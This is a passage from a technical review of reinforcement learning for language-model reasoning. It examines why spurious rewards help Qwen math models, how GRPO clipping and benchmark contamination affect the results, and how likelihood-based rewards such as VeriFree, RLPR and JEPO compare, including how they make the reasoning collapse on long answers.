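The result also depends on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models, including Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. The spurious rewards (random and incorrect) almost never improved models outside the Qwen family and made some worse. The OLMo models improved significantly only when the reward was based on correct answers.

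### A habit that happened to help

Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did and that the other models didn't. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. Nothing executed the code, so the model wrote down the output it expected and carried on. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for answers in prose. (A table in the paper gives 35% for prose, which doesn't fit the overall score of 49.4%.)

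Training made the model use code more often. Under most of the rewards, the share of answers with code reached about 90% within 15 steps, and under the random reward it climbed more slowly to 95.6%. On average, 58.3% of the accuracy gain came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code. Shao and colleagues also raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without training, by forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python". The same opening reduced Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

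Before training, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers, but it was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it. Training moved it from code toward prose, and these switches accounted for 93.9% of its gain. Both models improved mainly by choosing the better of two methods they could already use.

The use of code can't be the full explanation, though. When an answer had to avoid Python to earn any reward, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding incorrect answers still raised its MATH-500 score as much as before, and rewarding correct answers also continued to work. In the original run that rewarded correct answers, the model used code more often at first, then less often as its prose reasoning became more accurate. This suggests that rewarding correct answers taught the model something that the spurious rewards did not.

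### How a random reward could push in one direction

When a coin flip decides the reward, an answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as an equally large negative one, so the updates to each token's probability cancel out on average. Even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, that doesn't by itself explain why random rewards work, because most of the penalized answers are then correct too.

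Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping upsets this balance. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers, so a token's probability can change while the trainer is still using the batch. Let $\rho$ be the probability ratio from the GRPO formula, here for a single token, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.2. Once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, clipping cancels the upward push from positive advantages but not the downward push from negative ones. Below 0.8 the reverse happens. With random rewards, the average push is therefore

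$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number. This looks symmetrical, but the width of the neutral band depends on the token's original probability. A token that started at 0.02 meets a downward push above 0.024 and an upward push below 0.016. For a token that started at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. The average push on that token is never downward, so over many updates the model should concentrate on whatever it already tended to write.

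In the original experiments, the average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly flat without it. Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways and saw no reliable improvement in 650 steps, although some of these runs reached high accuracy by chance. The effect of clipping would occur in every model, but it helps only when the model's dominant habit is good.

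### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the correct reward but removed nearly all the data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single geometry problem, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same score. Training on the single problem also raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the full set lowered it to 42.2%. One geometry problem can't contain the algebra, number theory and science that these tests require, so the model must have had most of that knowledge already.

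Another problem, about the wind on a sail, worked about as well. The untuned model could already do every step before the last, and it often got the last one, the cube root of 2,048, right too. Wang and colleagues varied the label for this problem. Their training also included an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens.

| Training on the sail problem | Best MATH-500 score |
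|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Label 12.8 (the dataset's label, slightly off) | 74.8% |
| Label 12.7 (accurate) | 73.4% |
| Label 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0% |
| Label 929725 (wrong, and practically impossible to guess) | 64.4% |
| No reward, entropy bonus kept | 65.4% |

These are the best scores from each run, which overstates every run's performance, but the comparison is still useful. With the label 929725, almost no answer earns a reward, so the advantages are zero and any improvement must come from the entropy bonus. About 29 of the 39 points gained with the dataset's label could be gained without any reward. But training with the label 4 gave a lower score than training with no reward, so the choice of reward did affect the result. Training with a reward but no entropy bonus also worked, reaching 71.8%.

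Much of this improvement may come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain to correcting format failures, whether the model was trained on one problem or the full set. In one of their examples, the untuned model responded to an equation by repeating the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Evon's higher MATH score came mostly from the same kind of correction. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved much less, from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and to 43.2% with the full set.

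The choice of example still matters. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several disciplines works better than natural ones.

### What the sharpening theory assumes

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a theory of how a model could improve without outside information. They start from the observation that language models are often better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. Sharpening means training a model toward the answers that it scores highly itself. In the simplest version, the score is the log-probability that the starting model gives to the whole answer, $r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Substituting this into the formula for the ideally tuned model gives

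$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, training squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If the model had two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, they would become about 69% and 31%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the more likely answer approaches 100%. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

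Sharpening helps only if the model's most likely answers are good. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, sharpening makes that error more frequent. In tests with seven models and six tasks, Huang, Block and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step.

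The theory also depends on coverage, which is the probability that the starting model gives to high-quality answers. Suppose a trainer samples 50 answers to each question. If good answers have a probability of 5%, the chance of sampling at least one is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. If their probability is one in a million, the chance is about 0.005%, and the trainer will almost always be choosing among bad answers. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that sampling and then imitating the highest-scoring answers is close to the best method when coverage is sufficient. They also show that reinforcement learning can overcome poor coverage if it deliberately explores unfamiliar answers. The theory therefore doesn't imply that reinforcement learning can only repeat what the model already does well. Ordinary GRPO is a weak test of that claim because it has no term for seeking out untried answers.

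### Memorized problems and low starting scores

A model could also have memorized the benchmark during pretraining. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. This is strong evidence that many MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data.

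To test whether memorization explains the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Because the answers were long decimals, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with this reward and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untuned model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and inverting the correct reward quickly destroyed performance.

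Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains from spurious rewards. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't rule out other causes, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than its novelty. For example, a habit such as writing code without running it may be less useful in long arithmetic. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling stored answers. Contamination is also compatible with the clipping mechanism. Wu and colleagues use the same calculation to argue that clipping amplifies memorized answers, since those already have high probabilities.

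A low starting score can also make the gain from training look larger than it is. Qwen2.5-Math-7B performs much worse on MATH-500 with its official chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the model's turns, than without it. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. Shao's team reported in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt with no training, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model with supposedly better reasoning should at least beat the untuned model when the prompt includes a few worked examples.

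### A dispute that remains open

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenged both the clipping and the contamination explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with Shao and colleagues' settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. In their repeated runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of the original pattern. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the runs, because the ordinary part averages out to zero under random rewards, while a small but consistent bias can accumulate.

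Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, but training then became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when the training problems were harder. They conclude that a model's strength relative to the problems matters more than its family. However, they acknowledge that both the Llama model's base model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so the Llama result doesn't rule out contamination.

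The theory explains only part of this. If 8 of a model's 16 answers are correct, a correct reward puts those answers a combined 4 points above the group's average. If 12 are correct, the total is 3 points. Random rewards give correct answers an average advantage of zero over the group in both cases, so a strong model loses less when random rewards replace correct ones. This may explain why training is more stable in strong models, but not why their accuracy rises.

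Other attempts have not consistently reproduced the effect. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues (2025) in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes reduced accuracy. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training entirely on wrong labels generated by a model reduced accuracy and shortened the reasoning. The average reward was 149% higher than with clean labels because the model easily matched errors it already favored. The sharpening formula predicts this result when the favored answer is wrong, but the result conflicts with the large gain from incorrect labels in *Spurious Rewards*.

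*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. In these tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This weakens the results as evidence for memorization, because a question would also fit that definition if the model had learned to solve it.

Shao's team has become more cautious about what the gains mean. In the 2025 version of their paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract they revised in February 2026, they proposed clipping as the explanation and warned that large gains from random rewards need not reflect better capabilities. *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) still listed clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and called the question open, partly because the experiments differ in their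 prompts, models and clipping.

### Where the view holds

There is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math models can get much of their usual gain on short mathematics answers without an informative reward. Prompts, an entropy bonus, or training on a single problem can each produce a large part of it. The evidence that rewards are interchangeable is much weaker, even for these models. Rewarding correct answers gave the largest gain on MATH-500, had a clearer advantage on AIME 2025, and was the only reward that worked reliably on Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems.

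Mathematics tests are also unusually favorable to this view. A program checks one short answer, so a model can gain many points by finishing its work, putting the answer in the right place and choosing its better method. Very different rewards can encourage all three habits. There may be no comparable habit that improves every aspect of an essay. The model in *RLMR* may have been able both to write well and to follow constraints before training, but even then the reward determined which skill it used.

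None of these experiments tried random rewards on instruction following or creative writing. The ICML conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using spurious rewards as a control and testing on several model families, and both would be useful here. For instance, training with random rewards on the instructions from *VerIF* would show how much of the IFEval gain from soft constraints depended on the reward.

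## The view that reference-answer likelihood is a general reward

A program can check a short mathematical answer, but it can't reliably check a proof or an explanation of a contract. Datasets contain many good answers of this kind, and on the third view these are enough to provide a reward. The reward is the likelihood the model gives the reference answer after its own reasoning, and it could train a model in mathematics, law and essay writing without a separate checker for each.

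The reward also takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to write its own answer during training. A single pass over the reference gives the probability of every token in it. The reward can also distinguish between failed attempts. If one piece of reasoning raises the reference's probability from 1% to 5% and another leaves it at 1%, a checker would probably score both 0, but a likelihood reward would be higher for the first.

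Because the reference answer is fixed, the policy can change only the text that comes before it. If the reward is instead the likelihood of the model's own text, the model can raise it by repeating itself. Yoon and colleagues reward this likelihood only when it falls between a lower and an upper bound.

### Five formulas

Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the model's reasoning, $y^*$ the reference answer and $T$ its length in tokens. Let $p_t$ be the probability the model gives to token $t$ of the reference, given $x$, $z$ and the earlier reference tokens. Published methods combine these probabilities in different ways. The last two columns show each reward when every token has a probability of 0.8.

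| Reward | Formula | 5 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z) = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T$ | 0.33 | $4 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | $(p_1 + \dots + p_T)/T$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Log-probability | $\log p_1 + \dots + \log p_T$ | −1.1 | −44.6 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | $(\log p_1 + \dots + \log p_T)/T$ | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Group log-probability (JEPO) | $\log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z_i)$ | −1.1 | −44.6 |

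*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, which uses the model's probability of giving the reference answer after its reasoning as the reward. Suppose that probability is 30%. A checker that looks at one sampled answer gives a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree removes the randomness of sampling an answer, and Zhou and colleagues prove that this never makes the gradient estimate noisier. The equivalence holds only when a single string counts as correct. If the reference is 8/5, VeriFree gives no reward for any probability that the model puts on 1.6.

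Plain probability works poorly as a reward for long answers because it is the product of many numbers below 1. At 0.8 per token, a 200-token answer has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. If better reasoning raised every token's probability to 0.81, the answer would be 12 times as likely, but the reward would rise by less than $10^{-18}$. The log-probability would rise from −44.6 to −42.1, which is a large enough change to train on. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only training questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens.

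*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes the mean of the token probabilities instead, partly to reduce the influence of a single unlikely word. In the paper's example, a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The product is five times as large in the second case, while the mean only rises from 0.537 to 0.550. RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without reasoning, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change group-relative advantages, so the benefit presumably comes from the clipping, which gives zero to all reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely.

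*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes JEPO, which scores a group of reasoning attempts together. Suppose the reference has a probability of 0.9 after one attempt and 0.001 after another. Averaging the two log-probabilities gives −3.51, but JEPO takes the logarithm of the average probability, which is −0.80, so an occasional bad attempt lowers the score much less. The group score is also closer to the quantity that matters, the overall log-probability that the model reaches the reference by any route, and approaches it as the group grows. JEPO credits each attempt by comparing the group's score with what it would have been without that attempt.

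### A reward that also teaches the answer

In ordinary GRPO the reward is a number from outside the policy. A likelihood reward depends on the weights that training is changing, so its gradient has an extra term. For the log-probability reward it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)}_{\text{reasoning term}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,z)}_{\text{imitation term}}\Big]$$

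Once trainers subtract the average reward of the other reasonings on the same prompt, the reasoning term works like the GRPO update. The imitation term makes the reference answer more likely, whatever reasoning came before it. It is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, except that the model's own reasoning comes between the question and the answer. If the reasoning is empty, only the imitation term remains.

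VeriFree has the same two terms but multiplies both by the probability of the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues argue that this weighting matters when the reasoning is wrong. Suppose the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference answer is 6. The log-probability reward still trains the model to write 6 after that reasoning, which could teach it to ignore its own conclusions. In VeriFree the update would be tiny, because the model gives 6 a low probability after that reasoning.

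Some results from Tang and colleagues support this worry, at least for short answers. They put an adjustable weight on the imitation term and found that weights between 0 and 0.01 worked best on MATH. They suspect that with larger weights the model memorized the training answers regardless of its reasoning. On long proofs, however, a weight of about 1 worked best, and removing the imitation term made the final likelihood worse.

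### Short answers: the best guess and the other guesses

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of these rewards in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on two mathematics datasets with checkable answers, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), and on two datasets with long answers. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that subtracts from each reward the average of the other rewards in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the main runs on checkable problems, the model wrote 32 chains of reasoning per problem.

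The binary run rewarded answers that matched the reference exactly and gave a small reward to wrong answers in the right format. These results are for Qwen on MATH, averaged over two training runs for each reward. For greedy accuracy, the model outputs its most probable token at each step, and for sampled accuracy, it draws each token from its probabilities. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer, following the model's reasoning.

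| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 |
| Binary | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Mean token probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | 56.1% | 42.5% | 1.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |

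The greedy scores are nearly the same for every reward, so a likelihood reward can replace the checker if only the model's top answer matters. The log-probability reward also produced a much lower perplexity than the binary reward. But its sampled accuracy was 11 points lower, though still far above the starting model's.

These two differences have the same cause. Suppose that, for some kind of question, the model's reasoning leaves two candidate answers, one right 70% of the time and the other 30%. Under the probability reward, putting all the probability on the better candidate earns 0.70 on average, while splitting it 70/30 earns only 0.58. Under the log-probability reward, the split earns −0.61 on average, while putting 99% on the better candidate earns −1.39, because the reward is very low when the other candidate is right. A model trained on log-probability should therefore learn the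 split. Its greedy answer is still right 70% of the time, but its sampled answer is right only 58% of the time.

The log-probability reward thus improves the top answer and discourages overconfidence. Kwiatkowski and colleagues similarly argue that a model trained for success alone gains almost nothing from keeping a little probability on the right answer when it answers incorrectly. Perplexity is only an indirect sign of calibration because it also falls when the model gets more answers right. A direct test would check whether answers the model considers 70% likely are right 70% of the time.

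The pattern held for both models and both mathematics datasets. With the log-probability reward, greedy accuracy ranged from 0.4 points lower to 3.9 points higher than with the binary reward, but sampled accuracy was 7 to 13 points lower. On DeepScaleR, training with the binary reward worsened Qwen's perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9, while training with log-probability improved it to 1.8.

With four reasonings per problem, log-probability scored about 1.5 points below the binary reward in greedy accuracy on three of the four combinations of model and dataset. JEPO, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested only at this group size, scored 3.5 to 6.2 points above plain log-probability in sampled accuracy. JEPO's tolerance of occasional bad attempts may explain this, if it makes the model hedge less. With two runs per result, the differences in greedy accuracy are too small to rank the methods.

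The starting scores are low partly because answers had to match the reference exactly, so some of the gain may again come from learning the expected format. But the differences in sampled accuracy between rewards are much too large for this to explain, and they have a clear cause.

### Long answers: the reasoning disappears

The case for a general reward depends on answers that a program can't check. For these, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 proofs from the NuminaMath collection and about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with mostly long answers. The model wrote four reasonings per prompt, and the main runs had no KL penalty. These are Qwen's results on proofs:

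| Training | Perplexity of the reference proof | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 225.6 |
| Probability | 3.27 | 225.2 |
| Mean token probability | 2.78 | 10.0 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5.3 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | 2.78 | 9.0 |
| JEPO | 2.78 | 14.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 2.77 | 5.0 |

The model learned nothing from the plain probability reward, as the arithmetic predicts. With log-probability, the model's reasoning fell to five tokens, a count that includes formatting, so it had stopped reasoning. The reasoning term then had nothing to shape, and training reduced to imitating the reference, which is why the results matched supervised fine-tuning. On Alpaca, Qwen's reasoning shrank from 84 tokens to 17, and its perplexity again equalled that of supervised fine-tuning, at 2.44.

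Kwiatkowski and colleagues call log-probability universal because it was the only kind of reward that performed well everywhere. On long answers, however, it only matched the simpler method of imitating the reference answers directly. Mean token probability also came within 0.01 of it on proofs, so the results don't single out the logarithm as strongly as "universal" suggests. Long answers were evaluated only by the likelihood of the reference, so lower perplexity doesn't show that the model writes better proofs or more helpful answers.

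The collapse probably starts because, early in training, shorter reasoning gets a higher reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had the untuned Llama model write 1,000 reasonings for each of 100 problems per dataset. When all the proof problems were pooled, longer reasoning tended to have a very slightly higher log-probability, but within each problem it usually had a lower one. RLOO compares reasonings on the same problem, so the correlation within problems drives the update. On MATH, the plain probability reward correlated slightly and positively with reasoning length, and it produced no collapse.

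This explains why the reasoning shrinks, but not why it fails to come back. On mathematics problems with short answers, the log-probability reward also shortened the reasoning at first, and the length later recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider several explanations for the difference:

- Long reasoning is harder to learn, because the reward doesn't indicate which of the many tokens helped. Short reasoning would then lead early on and long reasoning would catch up later. But this doesn't explain why probability rewards caused no dip on mathematics, and it suggests that forcing the model to keep reasoning should have helped.
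- The model may be able to work things out internally while it writes a long proof. A short answer has too few tokens for this, so written reasoning remains useful.
- The untuned model finds the reference more likely directly after the question than after its own reasoning. The imitation term might also overpower the reasoning term, since the model isn't used to writing long proofs.

They tried three remedies. A stronger KL penalty preserved the reasoning, but the reference answers became less likely. A penalty for each token short of a minimum length (100, 150, 300 or 500 tokens) had the same two effects. The third was a warm start, in which the model first learned to write reference answers after samples of its own reasoning, without any training on the reasoning itself. After reinforcement learning, the model still wrote 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning, but its perplexity only matched that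 of supervised fine-tuning. There is no sign in these runs that the preserved reasoning was useful.

### What longer training might change

Tang and colleagues had reported a better result the year before. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the same source. At both sizes, JEPO gave held-out proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data, and was still ahead at the end of training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this training ran about ten times as long as theirs, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. They accept that more computation might have reproduced the gain.

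The two papers are therefore compatible, but neither isolates the effect of training time. Tang and colleagues also used larger models, a nonzero KL penalty, and a penalty for answers in the wrong format. Any of these could have kept the reasoning from disappearing before it became useful. Their comparison also measures training in passes through the data rather than computation. JEPO generates several chains of reasoning for each proof, so supervised fine-tuning might do better with an equal compute budget. Tang and colleagues measured only likelihood on the proofs, so they didn't establish that the models wrote better ones.

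They also warn against averaging the log-probability over the length of the answer, because doing so stopped JEPO from working well on proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that averaging made almost no difference. Judging by the formulas, both could be right. When each attempt is scored separately, dividing by length only changes how much each problem counts, because every attempt at a problem has the same reference answer. JEPO instead averages probabilities across attempts before taking the logarithm. Dividing by length first makes those probabilities much more similar, so good attempts no longer dominate the average.

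Results were more encouraging when Tang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 mathematics problems, at least 40% of which had answers that their rule-based checker couldn't verify. When a language model rechecked answers that the rules had rejected, JEPO finished slightly ahead of training with the rules alone, especially on problems that the rules couldn't handle. JEPO improved more slowly when the rules did all the scoring. The best results came from a combined method that used the rule-based reward when at least one sampled answer passed and JEPO when none did. These findings support using likelihood to learn from data that a checker would waste, more than using it to replace a good checker.

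For open-ended tasks, *OPERA* (2026) describes a reward for individual steps of self-reflection. A step counts as productive if it contains one of a list of reflection words and makes the reference response more likely by any amount. A limit on the total reward is meant to keep the model from adding redundant steps. This method rewards reasoning directly, whereas the log-probability reward can be just as high if the model doesn't reason.

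### Gains outside mathematics

The strongest evidence for a general reward comes from questions in other subjects that still have short answers. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with VeriFree on about 61,000 questions from many fields. They compared this with a run that used a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained to check whether each answer agreed with the reference. They tested the models on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subject areas, and SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines.

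| Model and test | Before training | Model-based checker | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

VeriFree did about as well as the checker without needing a second model. The checker's reward also penalized bad formatting and answers of the wrong length, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. When Zhou and colleagues removed all the mathematics from the training data, VeriFree still improved mathematics scores. Either the training taught a skill that carries over to mathematics or it brought out one the model already had, but this experiment doesn't show which.

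RLPR produced gains in other model families as well. This is important because random and incorrect rewards had mostly helped Qwen models. Yu and colleagues trained on 77,000 questions outside mathematics and reported the following averages over four general tests:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based reward | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 24.3% | 32.4% | 33.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40.5% | 44.4% | 48.5% |
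| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9% | 54.7% | 56.1% |

The rule-based reward was a weak baseline in this comparison. Yu and colleagues asked people to label sampled responses as right or wrong, then measured how often each reward ranked a right response above a wrong one. On general questions, the rule did so 61% of the time, a trained checker 69%, and RLPR's score about 90%, where guessing would give 50%. On mathematics, the rule reached 95%. These percentages are rough because the test used only 50 questions from each area, all chosen because the model had answered them both correctly and incorrectly.

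Replacing the mean with the probability of the whole answer lowered RLPR's score on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untuned model's 41.4%. The training questions had no limit on answer length, so the drop is consistent with the problem of vanishing probabilities.

Piao and Park (2026) give the cleanest comparison of the rewards in *GeneralThinker*. They trained Qwen2.5 with a binary reward and with a log-probability reward on the same 21,204 examples, a mix of general questions and MATH. On seven mathematics and science tests, the averages were nearly identical, at 31.48% and 31.49%. On four general tests, the log-probability reward averaged 36.37%, compared with 34.56% for the binary reward. It scored higher on all four, though by only 0.36 points on SuperGPQA. One possible reason is that the binary reward wastes more of the general questions, because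 it gives every attempt at a question the same score when all of them fail or all succeed.

Piao and Park's full method, GeneralThinker, also varies the credit within each piece of reasoning. It compares each token's likelihood when the prompt includes the correct answer with its likelihood under the original model without the answer, and gives more credit to tokens that the answer makes more likely. Without limits on these adjustments, training became unstable and the general average fell to 34.31%. With limits, the averages rose to 33.97% on mathematics and science and 37.04% on general tests. Likelihood can therefore provide finer feedback than one score per answer, but they acknowledge that a token may fit the answer without having helped to reach it.

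Piao and Park used greedy decoding, as did Zhou and colleagues on nearly all their tests, so those results could not reveal a loss of sampled accuracy. Yu and colleagues did sample their test answers, and RLPR still beat the rule-based reward. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, mean token probability lowered Qwen's sampled accuracy on MATH by eight points. The difference may come from the update. RLPR has no imitation term and reinforces the reasoning together with whatever answer the model wrote after it, which should concentrate probability on the model's usual answer. The two papers also differ in their test questions and in how strictly they graded answers, so likelihood rewards may not always lower sampled accuracy.

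Most of these tests are multiple-choice or ask for a short answer. They are good evidence that a likelihood reward can extend training to new subjects, but they provide little evidence about essays or advice, where a good answer can take many forms.

### Other wordings and long reasoning

*Checking the Checkers* identifies low scores for correct paraphrases as a remaining weakness of probability rewards. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms of the answers to their mathematics data, scores improved only slightly. This is mildly reassuring for mathematics, where answers usually have few equivalent forms, but a paragraph has far too many acceptable versions to list.

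*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes scoring the model's own answer instead. The reward is the probability that the model would produce the reference after giving that answer. If the model writes 1.6 and the reference is 8/5, the answer can still earn a high reward, because a model that recognizes the two as equal should assign the reference a high probability. This makes the reward more flexible, but also dependent on the model's ability to recognize equivalent answers.

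*Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem with long reasoning. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, as the reasoning grew longer, the probability rewards for reasoning that ended in right and wrong answers moved closer together, and the spread within each group shrank. This is probably because, after a long argument, the model's probabilities depend more on what it has already written than on whether the argument is sound. GRPO makes this worse because dividing by a small standard deviation turns accidental differences in reward into full-sized advantages.

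Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between their reward and response length. That doesn't contradict the newer result, because the average reward can stay level as responses get longer while the gap in reward between good and bad reasoning closes. Kao and colleagues also offer a theorem, but the measurements are better evidence, because one of the theorem's conditions is that differences specific to individual pieces of reasoning fade with length, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

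Kao and colleagues' remedy is to train less often on questions where the model is uncertain when asked to answer immediately, and to penalize longer reasoning only when all the attempts in a group are long and their rewards are nearly equal. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this raised RLPR's average over seven tests from 56.2% to 58.0%, and after 320 steps it had used 62% fewer tokens. But accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 43.4% to 40.7%. They suggest that favoring easier questions and shorter reasoning may have given the model less practice on problems that need a long argument.

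## Whether higher scores mean better answers: three rewards on the same instructions

When training raises the rewarded score, the model may have gained a skill or only learned to satisfy the scorer. Requests with checkable constraints help distinguish these cases, because a program can check whether an answer meets the constraints while a separate rating measures how well it serves the request. Yoon and colleagues trained models on 95,373 such requests with three kinds of reward: a rule alone, the rule plus a likelihood bonus, and the rule plus a judge's bonus.

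Their main test was IFBench, a benchmark from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). Each of its 300 prompts combines a real user's request with one or two constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. None of the 58 types of constraint appears in IFEval or the training data. A program checks whether each response meets the constraints, and the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rates the response's quality as an answer to the request without its constraints.

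Constraints can make a model's answers less comprehensive even without further training. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave seven instruction-tuned models ordinary questions with a trivial restriction, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". Language-model judges rated the answers 14% to 48% less comprehensive than the same models' unrestricted answers, and ten human raters, who didn't know which answer was which, found similar losses. Three of the models did better when they answered freely first and then rewrote the text to comply, keeping 59% to 96% of the original length. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that models do worse on tasks even when their original answer already met the added constraint.

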